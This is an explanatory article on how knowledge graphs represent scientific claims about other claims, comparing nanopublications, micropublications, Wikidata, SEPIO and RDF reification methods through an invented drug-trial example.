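# Typed knowledge graphs for scientific claims, and why claims about claims are hard for language models

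## What is a typed knowledge graph, and what is a claim about a claim?

A knowledge graph stores statements as a network in which nodes stand for things and labelled links stand for the relations between them. Volunteers build public graphs such as Wikidata, the companion database to Wikipedia, while companies such as Amazon and LinkedIn build graphs for their own use. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and reports that it became common after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. The paper adds that researchers still disagree about the exact definition.

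These graphs work well for plain statements about the world, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile." Scientific literature is harder to represent this way because much of it consists of statements about other statements. One researcher reports a result, another doubts it, and a third thinks the doubt is misplaced. A program that stores only the result loses the doubt and the response to it, which a careful reader would also want to know.

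### Triples, types and schemas

The smallest unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a statement made of a subject, a relation and an object. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains a standard format for triples called the Resource Description Framework (RDF). The introductory example in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) includes the statements that Bob is interested in the Mona Lisa and that Leonardo da Vinci created it. Because these two triples share a node, the Mona Lisa, a program can work out that Bob is interested in a painting by Leonardo, which neither triple contains by itself.

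The same thing works for science. Let claim X be that coffee raises blood pressure, and imagine two trials that tested it:

- (Result 1, supports, Claim X)
- (Result 2, opposes, Claim X)
- (Lee, reported, Result 2)

So far the labels mean nothing to a program, but types give them a meaning it can use. Result 1 and Result 2 get the type "trial result", Claim X gets the type "claim", and Lee gets the type "person". A schema then lists the types of node and link that the graph allows, with the rules for combining them. (An ontology is a schema with formal definitions.) One rule might be that every trial result is a piece of evidence, and another that an "opposes" link must run from a piece of evidence to a claim.

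With these rules, a program can answer the query "all evidence against X" by finding every node that counts as evidence and has an "opposes" link to Claim X. Here it returns Result 2, and following the "reported" link from Result 2 leads to Lee. Nobody had to label Result 2 as evidence, because the program inferred that from its type, trial result. If the schema also lists case reports and laboratory measurements as evidence, the same query will find any that are added later and oppose Claim X.

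Types can also let a program catch nonsensical statements, depending on what the schema is for. Hogan and colleagues distinguish semantic schemas, which a program uses to infer new statements, from validating schemas, which it uses to check existing ones. Suppose a contributor mistakenly enters (Result 2, opposes, Lee), and the schema defines the object of "opposes" as a claim. A program using a validating schema would report an error, while one using a semantic schema would infer that Lee is a claim.

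SHACL is W3C's language for writing such checks. The version in force dates from 2017, and *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a working draft of its successor. The draft's starter example requires that each person have at most one social security number, in the right format, and that any employer have the type "company". A program checks each person in the data and reports any violations.

Types like these are in daily use in biomedicine. SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, turns sentences from medical papers into triples. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* gives an example sentence about an MRI scan that revealed a small stroke. The resulting triple links a node of type "Diagnostic Procedure" to a node of type "Disease or Syndrome" through the relation "diagnoses".

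A well-typed triple can be false. If someone had swapped "supports" and "opposes" in the coffee example, every type check would still pass. A query for "all evidence against X" also returns only the evidence that someone has entered. Because most knowledge graphs are incomplete, the usual convention is to treat a missing link as unknown rather than false, so an empty answer does not mean that nobody has evidence against X.

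### Fact, claim and evidence

A claim is a statement that someone puts forward as true, whether or not it is. Evidence is data, an observation or a study result that someone offers for or against a claim. A graph can record that researchers have come to accept a claim, but labeling the claim a fact does not make it true.

Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) argue in *Micropublications* that a model of facts still in the making has to include the evidence as well as the statements and their sources. Their example is the statement that mosquitoes transmit malaria. Today this is a textbook fact, and hardly anyone asks for the evidence. In the late nineteenth century it was an open question, and a scientist would have had no good reason to believe the statement without data. The wording is the same, but researchers have since examined the evidence and gradually come to agree. In principle, they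 could reopen the question.

Claims in scientific papers almost always come with hedges, which are words such as "may" or "suggests" that weaken the writer's commitment. The hedge is part of the claim, so a researcher who writes that coffee may raise blood pressure has not claimed that it does.

One item can be both a claim and evidence. Lee's result is evidence against Claim X, but it is also a claim Lee makes, and a critic may dispute it with a further claim.

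### Asserting a statement and mentioning it

Someone who writes "Bob claims that Alice's family name is Liddell" asserts something about Bob, but only mentions the statement about Alice's name without asserting that it is true. People handle this distinction effortlessly in conversation, but someone has to build it into a graph.

The example comes from W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), which distinguishes a proposition from its assertion. A triple denotes a proposition, which can be true or false. Asserting the triple means claiming that the proposition is true. A graph is equivalent to all its asserted triples joined by "and", so strictly speaking, one false assertion makes the whole graph false.

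Version 1.2 of RDF, which became a candidate standard in April 2026, lets a triple appear inside another triple without being asserted. The graph can then record Bob's claim about the name without asserting that he is right. If the graph's maintainers decide that he is, they can assert the inner triple by also entering it on its own. Nesting triples this way is one form of reification, which turns a statement into a node so that other statements can refer to it.

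### A sentence with four statements in it

A nested claim is a claim whose subject matter is another claim. Bob's is a simple one. The following sentence is harder, though most researchers would read past it without slowing down. It is invented, as are the drug and the three researchers:

> Rao (2025) finds unconvincing Ortiz's (2023) argument that confounding may explain Chen's (2021) finding that drug D lowers mortality.

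Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both who gets a treatment and how those people fare. The treatment and the outcome are then correlated even if the treatment does nothing. For example, doctors might give drug D mostly to patients with mild disease. Of 1,000 patients on the drug, 800 have mild disease and 200 have severe disease. Of 1,000 patients without it, 200 have mild disease and 800 have severe disease. If 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases die, with or without the drug, there are 160 deaths among the treated and 340 among the untreated. Drug D appears to cut mortality by more than half, even though it has no effect. A researcher who compared patients with the same severity of disease would see no difference.

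Ortiz argues that Chen's data might look the same even if drug D did not lower mortality. This disputes the step from the data to the conclusion, without claiming that drug D fails to lower mortality.

The sentence contains four statements, each wrapped around the one before:

| | Statement | Holder | Attitude | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug D lowers mortality | Chen, but only through statement 2 | – | – |
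| 2 | Chen finds that statement 1 is true | Chen | presents it as a study result | none |
| 3 | Ortiz argues that confounding may explain the finding in statement 2 | Ortiz | argues for it | "may" |
| 4 | Rao finds the argument in statement 3 unconvincing | Rao | rejects the argument | none |

The holder of a claim is the person, paper or group it is attributed to, and the attribution is the link between the claim and its holder. Statement 1 is about the world and names no holder. Only statement 2 attributes it to Chen. The word "find" can mislead here, because Chen's finding is a study result, while Rao's "finds unconvincing" is a judgement about somebody else's reasoning.

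Nesting depth is the number of statements wrapped around the innermost claim about the world. Here it is three: Chen's, Ortiz's and Rao's. Each named holder counts as one layer, and "may" counts as a property of Ortiz's layer. The count excludes whoever wrote the sentence. That person vouches for the report of the dispute and would add a fourth layer if the graph recorded them.

Other conventions count layers differently. In *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature*, Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and Rindflesch (2017) analyse a real sentence reporting that results suggest ibuprofen may have potential in treating breast cancer. Their method puts the treatment statement inside a statement for "may", which in turn goes inside one for "suggest". Counting this way would give the drug D sentence more than three layers. The choice of convention matters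 little as long as it is applied consistently.

### Flattening

Now suppose a program reads the sentence about drug D and stores this:

- (drug D, lowers, mortality)

The triple is well typed, so it passes every check, but it records the sentence badly. Someone who asks the graph which drugs lower mortality will get drug D with no sign that anyone disputes it, and a search for objections will find nothing. If Chen retracts the paper, the graph's maintainers cannot tell that this triple depended on it. Other programs may also combine the triple with others and draw further conclusions from a claim that the sentence only mentions.

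This error is called flattening, which means recording a nested claim as if the graph itself asserted its inner claim. It can happen at any layer. A program that extracted only the middle of the sentence might store the statement that confounding explains Chen's finding, which flattens Ortiz's claim and drops the "may". Depending on which part the program extracted, the same sentence could yield a triple in favour of drug D or one that explains away the evidence for it, and neither would mention Rao.

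This happens in real databases such as SemMedDB, which held more than 85 million of SemRep's triples by 2017. Kilicoglu and colleagues cite a paper in which researchers raised the question of whether lower levels of the molecule VCAM-1 had caused a drop in microalbuminuria, the leakage of small amounts of protein into the urine. The researchers wrote that the question "deserves further investigation", but SemRep produced a plain triple: VCAM-1 disrupts microalbuminuria. *Text summarization as a decision support aid* includes a case closer to drug D. Researchers had written that their results "suggest the possibility" of using the drug cetuximab against endometrial cancer, but the triple was "cetuximab TREATS endometrial carcinoma".

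To see how common this is, Kilicoglu and colleagues checked SemRep's triples from 500 abstracts by hand. After they removed the ones SemRep had got wrong, 5,328 remained. The source text presented 88.4% of these as fact. It presented most of the others as probable or possible, or left open whether they were true, and it denied 92. For example, one abstract states that the blood-pressure drug losartan does not produce cough, but the triple is "Losartan CAUSES Coughing".

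The rate of 11 or 12% probably understates the problem. The study's labels grade how certain a statement is but do not record who holds it, so a triple can count as fact even when it omits who holds the claim. The hedged minority may also matter most to researchers, since that is where the open questions are. SemRep follows hand-written rules and is older than today's language models, so its error rate cannot be used to estimate theirs.

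People flatten claims too. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* describes how a chain of papers can turn a hypothesis into a fact "through citation alone". In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced two popular figures through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of its fresh water. Along 9% of the citation paths, a cautious statement such as "approximately 70%" became an unqualified one without new data. Along about 8%, authors made a firm claim vaguer. Someone who doubts a sentence in a paper can look up the reference, but a program that queries a flattened graph has only the triple.

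Doing better is difficult for two reasons. The first is encoding, because designers need a format that keeps four statements, three holders and a "may" separate, and that people can still query easily. The second is extraction. No team can read millions of papers by hand, so the work has to be done by language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that processes the sentence about drug D has to work out who holds which claim, how firmly they hold it, and that Rao's complaint is about Ortiz's argument, not the drug.

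## What types of node and link do graphs of scientific claims use?

Most graphs of scientific claims give each claim its own node. They differ in what else gets a node, which links can connect claims, and where they record who holds a claim and how it is hedged. The sentence about drug D is a useful test of these designs. In it, Chen finds that the drug lowers mortality, Ortiz argues that confounding may explain the finding, and Rao is unconvinced by Ortiz.

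### Nanopublications

A nanopublication is a single claim packaged with a record of its origin. It has three main parts, each a small graph:

- The assertion contains the claim itself, as one or more triples.
- The provenance records where the claim came from, such as a paper or a database.
- The publication information records who created the nanopublication, when, and under what licence.

Named graphs keep the parts separate by giving each set of triples its own identifier. *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, by Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, gives an example from CoreKB, a database of links between genes and cancers. The assertion is that the gene ANP32A acts as a tumour suppressor in pancreatic cancer. The provenance records that a program generated the claim from CoreKB, and the publication information gives the creator and a date in November 2023.

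This format separates the source of a finding from the person who entered it, whereas a simpler format might confuse the two. For drug D, the provenance would name Chen, and the publication information would name whoever entered the finding.

Every nanopublication also has a permanent identifier, so other nanopublications can refer to it. Ortiz's argument would be a second nanopublication that refers to Chen's, Rao's would be a third that refers to Ortiz's, and the chain could continue indefinitely. The nanopublication network already uses such references for maintenance, as *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) explains. To retract a nanopublication, its author publishes another one that refers to it. The servers then flag the original as invalid but keep it readable.

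The nanopublication format has no standard place for a hedge such as Ortiz's "may", so whoever writes the assertion has to find a vocabulary that expresses the hedge or leave it out. Clark and colleagues objected in 2014 that nanopublications model only the statement, not its evidence. Nanopublications had a part labelled "Support" at the time, but it held search terms such as species and cell type.

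Menotti and colleagues add that the standard format traces a claim to a single source. If ten papers support a link between the gene BRAF and a cancer and two papers dispute it, a standard nanopublication cannot show the balance of evidence. They therefore include a fourth graph that lists the supporting and conflicting sources and can record how reliable each one is. They have published 197,511 of CoreKB's claims this way.

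The nanopublication network is still small. On 4 May 2026, one of its public servers held 79,672 nanopublications from 616 signers. Of those the server could match to a known signer, one bot had signed about 41%, and the top ten signers had signed about 87%. The bot belongs to a tool that research communities use to record how they manage data, so its nanopublications are not scientific findings. Other entries are administrative, such as retractions and endorsements of other signers.

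Menotti and colleagues cite a much larger total, more than 10 million nanopublications worldwide. Much of the gap may exist because researchers have converted whole databases into the format, while the new network accepts only signed entries. Scientists publish more than seven million articles a year, according to *The Grammar of FAIR* (Vogt and Mons, 2025), so the server held about one nanopublication for every 90 articles published in a year.

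### Micropublications

Clark and colleagues designed micropublications to represent whole arguments. The smallest possible one is a statement with its attribution, which is close to a nanopublication written in plain English. Larger ones can use these types of node:

- **Statement:** a declarative sentence. The main statement of the argument is the claim.
- **Data:** for example, a table or an image.
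- **Method:** a procedure or a material, such as a strain of mice.
- **Attribution:** who made the statement.
- **Qualifier:** a word, phrase or reference that modifies a statement.

The two main links are "supports" and "challenges". A method supports the data it produced, the data support a statement, and the statement supports the claim. In symbols, a micropublication is

MP = ⟨A_MP, c, A_c, Φ, R⟩

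Here Φ is the set of nodes, c is the claim, A_c is the claim's attribution, and A_MP records who turned the argument into a micropublication. R is the set of links between nodes, divided into support links R⁺ and challenge links R⁻. The definition requires R⁺ to be a strict partial order with c as its greatest element, so support links never form a cycle, and every supporting item supports the claim either directly or through other items.

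Clark and colleagues tried this on a 2010 paper by Spilman and others, which claimed that the drug rapamycin can slow or block an Alzheimer's-like disease in genetically engineered mice. The argument depends partly on a statement that these mice are a good model of the disease, for which the paper cites earlier work. Clark's team linked that statement to the specific passage meant to support it, which revealed a mismatch that a citation of the whole paper would not show. The passage was about a line of mice called J6, but Spilman's team had used a line called J20, which the earlier paper barely mentioned.

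A micropublication also distinguishes between asserting a node, which means introducing it, and quoting one from elsewhere. Ortiz's micropublication would quote Chen's finding and assert the argument about confounding. Rao's would quote Ortiz's argument and assert an objection to it. Statements can stay in the authors' own words, which preserves the "may". But an ordinary query program can do little with an English sentence, so Clark and colleagues allow a curator to add a formal translation, though they do not require one.

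### The Open Research Knowledge Graph and Wikidata

The Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG) is mainly a tool for comparing papers. Its central type of node is the research contribution (Jaradeh, Prinz and colleagues, *Open Research Knowledge Graph*, 2019). Each contribution has links to the problem it addresses, the method it uses and at least one result. A paper can contain several contributions. Users compare contributions instead of whole papers, which keeps irrelevant material out of the comparison (*Generate FAIR Literature Surveys with Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, 2020).

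Beyond this basic structure, the 2019 design let contributors describe problems, methods and results in any vocabulary. This makes it easy to add a paper but hard to keep entries consistent. About half of the 12 conference authors who tried an early version did not clearly separate problem, method and result. The later *Curation Modeling Guideline for the Open Research Knowledge Graph* gives recommendations for ORKG contributors.

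The ORKG records who holds a claim only indirectly, since a result belongs to a contribution and the contribution belongs to a paper. Users can annotate individual triples, but these annotations typically record who entered the triple and when. A user could create a "disputes" link from Ortiz's contribution to Chen's, but another user might call the same relation "criticises", and a query for one would miss the other.

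Wikidata has a more uniform structure. A statement consists of an item, a property and a value. Editors can add qualifiers for details such as a date, references for sources, and a rank of "preferred", "normal" or "deprecated".

Wikidata can hold conflicting statements, each with its own source. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, discuss the painting *Salvator Mundi*, which some experts attribute to Leonardo da Vinci, while at least six other theories favour other artists. Wikidata can record all of these attributions. Vitali and Pasqual object that the ranks Wikidata gives statements are informal, so every application has to decide for itself what a rank implies about a statement's truth.

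A Wikidata editor could enter the claim that drug D lowers mortality, cite Chen, and add the qualifier "statement disputed by" with Ortiz as its value. The editor could not then attach Rao to the Ortiz qualifier, because a qualifier cannot have qualifiers of its own. Wikidata also publishes its best-ranked statements a second time as plain triples, without qualifiers or references. Anyone who queries only those triples will get the claim without the dispute the editor recorded.

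### SEPIO and the evidence about genes

The Monarch Initiative, which combines data on genes and disease, first developed the Scientific Evidence and Provenance Information Ontology (SEPIO). SEPIO's developers later turned the ontology into a general model that each field can adapt, according to *SEPIO Modeling Framework* by the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH). GA4GH uses the model in a draft standard for claims about genetic variants.

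The model separates the content of a claim from the act of making it. GA4GH's version has four main types:

- **Proposition:** a possible fact, whether or not anyone has ever asserted it.
- **Statement:** what a particular person or group claims about a proposition on a particular occasion.
- **Evidence line:** an argument for or against a proposition, based on one or more pieces of evidence.
- **Study result:** data from a study about something of interest, such as a variant.

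GA4GH's *Proposition* uses the example that a certain variant in the gene HRAS causes Costello syndrome, a rare developmental disorder. One curator judges that laboratory data give this proposition moderate support. A second curator reaches the same judgement from data on how common the variant is. A third considers both arguments and classifies the variant as disease-causing. All three assessments refer to the same proposition node, so a program can link them as being about the same possible fact.

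A statement has a direction ("supports", "disputes" or "neutral") and can also have a strength. As GA4GH's *Modeling Foundations* explains, this makes it possible to record weak evidence for a proposition without asserting it. A curator could translate Ortiz's "may" as a low strength, though this might lose some of the word's meaning.

Evidence can include other people's statements, as it does in one version of ClinVar, a public archive in which laboratories report whether they think genetic variants cause disease. ClinGen's *Statements* describes the version, which uses GA4GH's format. This version has a statement for each laboratory's submission, and further statements that combine the submissions about a variant, or about a variant and a condition. The evidence lines of the combined statements contain the submissions.

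Everything in this model must support, dispute or be neutral towards a proposition. To record Rao's view, a curator would first have to create the proposition that confounding explains Chen's finding. Ortiz's statement would weakly support that proposition, and Rao's would dispute the case for it.

### Which designs can hold a claim about a claim?

As before, each named holder adds one layer of depth.

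| Design | Where the holder goes | Where the hedge goes | Can it hold a claim about a claim? | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanopublications | Provenance part | No standard place | Yes, by referring to another nanopublication | No limit |
| Micropublications | Attribution node | The statement's wording, or a qualifier node | Yes, by quoting a claim and supporting or challenging it | No limit |
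| ORKG | The paper that contains the contribution | No standard place | Only with links that contributors define themselves | No fixed limit, but usually 1 |
| Wikidata | References | Qualifiers | Yes, with a qualifier such as "statement disputed by" | 2 |
| SEPIO, as GA4GH uses it | The person or group behind the statement | Direction and strength | Yes, as evidence for or against a proposition | No limit |

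Giving each claim an identifier is enough to allow claims about claims to any depth. Getting two contributors to record the same objection in the same way is harder, and a query finds only the objections recorded with the link type it specifies. For the drug D sentence, micropublications would preserve the most of what the researchers wrote, while GA4GH's model would probably be easier to query.

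### Designing a schema

A good way to start designing a graph is to write down the questions it must answer, which ontology designers call competency questions. One example from Jaradeh and colleagues is "Who has applied CRISPR/Cas to butterflies?" (CRISPR/Cas is a gene-editing method). When they added "butterfly" to a Google Scholar search for CRISPR, they got more than 600 results, many of them irrelevant. The search could also miss papers that use the scientific name, Lepidoptera. To answer the question, a graph needs nodes for methods and organisms, and it must treat the two names as equivalent.

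Clark and colleagues likewise described nine uses for their model before they defined its types. For a graph about drug D, the questions might include:

- **Who disputes Chen's finding?** This requires holders and a link for disagreement.
- **Which objections has someone answered?** This requires a node for each objection, since a reply such as Rao's has to point to something.
- **Which findings come from randomised trials?** This requires a type for each study design.

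A schema that has to support fewer questions can have fewer fields, which means less work for whoever fills them in. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, 2026) limits this work by making many of its fields conditional. Of about twenty fields, six are always compulsory. For example, a curator has to give the mode of inheritance only when the evidence concerns human genetics and a whole gene. SHACL rules enforce three of these conditions, and curators check the others by hand.

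Designers should also reuse existing vocabularies where they can, so that other people's programs can read the graph. Shared terms are not enough, though, because the same statement can be represented by graphs with different structures. *Semantic Units* (Vogt, Kuhn and Hoehndorf, 2023) represents the sentence "ObjectX weighs 5 kilograms" using two established ontologies, one from biomedicine and one from ecology. The two graphs are structured so differently that a program would have difficulty detecting that they mean the same thing. The paper therefore recommends a fixed pattern of nodes and links for each kind of statement.

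Bouzinier and Etin borrowed their overall structure from FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, and their definition of confidence from SEPIO. They separate how firmly a paper states a finding from how sound its methods are, so a careful study that reports no effect can get a high credibility rating.

Graphs also differ in how finely they divide a paper's contents. GA4GH's *Evidence Line* compares two approaches to a single publication about a genetic variant. Curators at CIViC, a database of variants in cancer, treat all its results as one evidence line. Guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics would divide them into two, one for the argument that the variant and the disease occur together in families and one for the argument that the patients' symptoms are highly specific to the gene. If the family data later proved unreliable, a curator with two evidence lines could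 keep the second, while a curator with only one would have to reassess the whole paper.

Dividing papers into smaller statements takes more work. Bouzinier and Etin's pilot study produced 95 assertions from only six papers, or about 16 per paper. Vogt and Mons suggest giving each small statement an identifier and combining the statements into larger units, which can also have identifiers. Users can then work at whichever level they need, but someone still has to create the small statements.

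### When do two papers make the same claim?

Suppose a fourth invented researcher, Diaz, also finds that drug D lowers mortality. Chen's patients were over 65 and took 10 mg a day, while Diaz's were between 40 and 64 and took 20 mg a day.

If the graph merges the two findings into "drug D lowers mortality", Diaz will appear to have replicated Chen's result. A doctor who asks about giving 20 mg to a 70-year-old will find two supporting studies, although neither tested that combination. Ortiz's objection will also seem to apply to both findings. That would be a mistake if Diaz ran a randomised trial, because chance would then decide who gets the drug, and doctors could not give it mostly to patients with mild disease.

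If a graph keeps the findings completely separate, someone looking for further evidence on Chen's claim will not find Diaz's study, even though it is clearly relevant. Since no two studies have exactly the same patients, a strict enough rule for merging claims would leave every claim with only one supporting study.

A better solution is to store the specific claims and the general one:

- Claim 1: drug D lowers mortality (age: over 65; dose: 10 mg)
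- Claim 2: drug D lowers mortality (age: 40 to 64; dose: 20 mg)
- Claim 3: drug D lowers mortality
- (Claim 1, supports, Claim 3)
- (Claim 2, supports, Claim 3)

GA4GH's propositions can work like this, because a proposition includes its qualifiers as well as its subject, relation and object. Claims 1 and 2 are different propositions if age and dose are qualifiers. The links are labelled "supports" because a benefit in one age group at one dose is evidence of a general benefit but does not prove it. Ortiz's objection is linked only to Claim 1. A program that follows the links from Claim 3 will find both studies and the conditions each one tested.

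In Clark and colleagues' model, curators can group claims with sufficiently similar meanings and choose one to represent the group. The representative is called a holotype, after the specimen that biologists use to define a species. The group for "rapamycin inhibits mTOR" includes a claim from a 1994 paper that uses an older name for the protein, RAFT1. Merging these claims is harmless because only the wording differs. Since people may disagree about which claims are similar enough, the model represents each grouping as a claim with its own attribution, which others can challenge.

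Software can also make bad merges easier to undo. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that turns medical papers into recommendations. The system merges duplicate claims but keeps a record of every source paper and its study design, so anyone who doubts a merge can go back to the original papers.

Whether a difference matters depends on the questions people will use the graph to answer. A graph that helps doctors choose a dose has to keep Chen's and Diaz's claims apart, but one that only lists which drugs researchers have linked to lower mortality could safely merge them.

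## How can a graph mention a statement without asserting it?

A triple holds only a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose a graph contains (drug D, lowers, mortality), and someone wants to add that this is Chen's finding. Adding (drug D, reported by, Chen) would not record that, because a triple describes its subject, and the subject here is drug D, not the statement that it lowers mortality.

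DBpedia, a public graph derived from Wikipedia, has this problem. *Easy and complex* (Rupp, Schnabel and Eckert, 2022) gives the example of an entry that combines the year a structure was built, 1889, with a link to the Wikipedia article that supplied the data. Taken literally, the entry means that the structure itself came from the article.

A graph of claims therefore has to turn the statement into something that other triples can point to, without asserting it, since the graph's maintainers may not want to take Chen's side. People who catalogue art and historical objects have the same problem, because experts often disagree about the objects. The field calls the solution "expressing without asserting" (Nixon, Presutti and colleagues, 2026, *Preserving Contextual Information in Cultural Heritage Metadata Through Multidimensional Knowledge Graphs*). RDF, the web standard for triples, has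 at least six ways of making statements about statements, but not all of them avoid asserting the original statement.

### Standard reification

The oldest method dates from the first draft of RDF. It creates a node for the statement and describes the node with four triples:

- (Finding 1, type, statement)
- (Finding 1, subject, drug D)
- (Finding 1, predicate, lowers)
- (Finding 1, object, mortality)

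RDF calls the relation the "predicate". Finding 1 is now an ordinary node, so (Chen, finds, Finding 1) attributes it to Chen. The graph does not contain the triple (drug D, lowers, mortality), and a program is not allowed to infer it from the description of Finding 1.

*On Reasoning with RDF Statements about Statements using Singleton Property Triples* (Nguyen, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2015) criticizes the method for this, because a program cannot use the description to reason about the triple itself. The criticism is fair for a graph that records when professors worked at which university, which is the paper's example. But in a graph of disputed findings, the separation between description and assertion keeps Chen's claim from being treated as a fact.

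Most other complaints are about bulk. *Foundations of an Alternative Approach to Reification in RDF* (Hartig and Thompson, 2019) objects that every statement needs four extra triples and that every query has to match them again. Its example is a query for Bob's age and the source of that information. The query needs four lines to find the statement about his age, and would need four more to find the one about his name.

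Few people use reification. In July 2022, Rupp and colleagues sent a test query to public RDF databases listed on Wikidata and found reification in five of the roughly 70 that worked. By then, W3C had moved it out of the binding part of the RDF standard.

### Relation nodes and singleton properties

A designer can also create a node for the relationship. This is called an n-ary relation, because the node can connect any number of things:

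- (drug D, has reported effect, Effect 1)
- (Effect 1, outcome, mortality)
- (Effect 1, direction, decrease)
- (Effect 1, reported by, Chen)

This suits relationships with more than two participants, and a dose or an age group could easily be added to Effect 1. Whether it avoids flattening depends entirely on the names of the links. With "has reported effect", the graph asserts only that a report exists, but if a designer shortened the name to "has effect", the graph would assert that the drug works.

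Rupp and colleagues object that switching to relation nodes can break existing applications. A program that looks for a direct link from drug D to mortality will no longer find one. Many users aren't interested in the extra details but still have to go through the additional node.

Singleton properties put the identifier on the link instead. Each statement gets its own private version of the relation:

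- (drug D, lowers#1, mortality)
- (lowers#1, singleton property of, lowers)
- (Chen, finds, lowers#1)

An ordinary search for what drug D lowers would miss this, because "lowers#1" is a different relation from "lowers". Nguyen and colleagues wanted such searches to work, so they added a rule that makes every singleton property a subproperty of the general one. If one relation is a subproperty of another, any two things connected by the narrower relation are also connected by the broader one. A program can then reason in two steps:

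1. "Lowers#1" is a singleton property of "lowers", so it is a subproperty of "lowers".
2. Drug D has the relation "lowers#1" to mortality, so drug D lowers mortality.

With this rule, the program can validly infer an unqualified version of Chen's finding. The rule works better for the professors, but the program still drops the dates when it infers that someone works for a university. Nguyen and colleagues leave that problem open and acknowledge that the method also generates a huge number of relations. Rupp and colleagues note that the documentation for GraphDB, a graph database that supports singleton properties, recommends against using them.

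### Named graphs

Nanopublications use named graphs to keep their parts separate. The database stores each triple with a fourth element, the identifier of the graph it belongs to. Chen's finding could be a graph called Finding 1 that contains only (drug D, lowers, mortality), and a triple outside that graph would attribute Finding 1 to Chen.

RDF does not specify what it means to put a triple in a named graph. W3C's specification does not even require the name to denote the graph. In an example from the W3C primer, one named graph holds data from a social network and another holds data from Wikidata. The names are supposed to represent the sources, but RDF has no standard way to express this, so users have to know it already. RDF therefore allows one program to treat Finding 1 as a quotation and another to merge all the graphs and report that drug D lowers mortality.

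*Semantics of Conjectures* (2021) proposes an extension to fix this. A "conjecture" is a specially marked named graph that leaves the truth of its contents open, and it can contain other conjectures. If the maintainers later accept one, an operation called "collapse to reality" asserts it. According to *Representing provenance and track changes of cultural heritage metadata in RDF* (2023), each conjectured triple uses its own relation, so the original triple never appears. This resembles a singleton property without the rule that flattens it, and should protect Chen's finding even in a program that ignores the marking. However, the extension is not part of the RDF standard.

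Named graphs can also become unwieldy. Nixon and colleagues point out that if every statement needs its own context, the database ends up with many tiny graphs.

### RDF-star

Hartig and Thompson's alternative was to write one triple inside another:

- ((drug D, lowers, mortality), found by, Chen)

This takes one triple, whereas standard reification takes five. The inner triple can be the subject or object of the outer one and can contain further triples to any depth. Several database makers adopted the idea, which became known as RDF-star.

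The original version did assert the inner triple. Hartig and Thompson defined the meaning of their format by translating it into ordinary RDF, and the translation also includes every embedded triple on its own. This suits people who want to add a source or a date to something they already believe, but it also asserts any claim they mention but do not believe. *Edge Labelled Graphs and Property Graphs; a comparison from the user perspective* (2022) reports that a participant in a user study noticed this problem, objecting that a query could be answered only by ignoring other remarks in the graph, such as one that "Adrian works for X" is a false claim by Bob. A W3C community group changed this in 2021, so an embedded triple now counts as asserted only if it also appears by itself.

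Another problem remained. In RDF-star, two triples with the same subject, relation and object are the same triple, so remarks about them get mixed together. Recall that Chen tested 10 mg of drug D and Diaz tested 20 mg. If both findings have the form (drug D, lowers, mortality), the graph will contain four remarks about one triple:

- found by Chen
- found by Diaz
- dose 10 mg
- dose 20 mg

The graph doesn't show who tested which dose. Vogt and colleagues make the same objection, as do Tomaszuk and Hyland-Wood (2020) in *RDF 1.1*.

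### Triple terms and reifiers in RDF 1.2

RDF 1.2 keeps the idea of writing a triple inside another triple but adds a node between the inner triple and any remarks about it. The inner triple is called a triple term, and it denotes a proposition. The node is called a reifier, and a link called "reifies" connects it to the triple term:

- (Finding 1, reifies, (drug D, lowers, mortality))
- (Chen, finds, Finding 1)

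*Foundation of triple terms and reification*, a tutorial by working group members Champin, Franconi and colleagues (2025), explains how a proposition can exist in the graph without being true. An interpretation of a graph lists the pairs of things for which each relation holds. In the tutorial's example, the list for "married" contains the pair Liz and Richard, so the proposition that Liz married Richard is true. The list for "made of" does not contain the moon and cheese, so the proposition that the moon is made of cheese is false under this interpretation. The triple (moon, made of, cheese) still denotes that proposition, and John can believe it. If someone asserted the triple, the graph would be true only under interpretations whose "made of" list includes the pair.

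Liz and Richard also show why reifiers are useful. They were married from 1964 to 1974 and again from 1975 to 1976. Both marriages correspond to the same proposition, that Liz married Richard. Attaching the dates directly to that proposition would give it two start dates and two end dates, with no way to pair them. Each marriage therefore gets its own reifier, with its own dates. Chen's and Diaz's findings can likewise be separate reifiers of the same proposition, each with the right dose.

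A triple term can appear only as the object of a triple, so a remark about a proposition must have a reifier as its subject, not the proposition itself. By definition, a triple also cannot contain itself, directly or through other triples. Reifiers are ordinary nodes, however, so two researchers can still dispute each other's claims.

The "reifies" link is deliberately vague. According to W3C, a reifier can be a statement, a belief, an event that made the proposition true, or a situation in which it is true. A marriage makes "Liz married Richard" true, but Chen's finding does not make "drug D lowers mortality" true. A program cannot distinguish these cases using only the link, so the schema should give each reifier a type, such as "finding" or "argument".

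The notation also makes it easy to flatten a claim by accident. In Turtle, a common text format for RDF, these two lines look alike:

```
:Chen :finds << :drugD :lowers :mortality >> .
:drugD :lowers :mortality {| :foundBy :Chen |} .
```

The first line only mentions that drug D lowers mortality. The second asserts it and adds that Chen found it. Someone used to annotating facts could easily choose the second form for a disputed claim.

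W3C published the core specification of RDF 1.2 as a Candidate Recommendation on 7 April 2026, which means the design has been widely reviewed and W3C is gathering experience from implementers. The formal semantics reached the same stage that day, and W3C asked for feedback on the semantics by 5 May (W3C, 2026). The core specification cannot advance until the semantics and at least one text format have met their own criteria.

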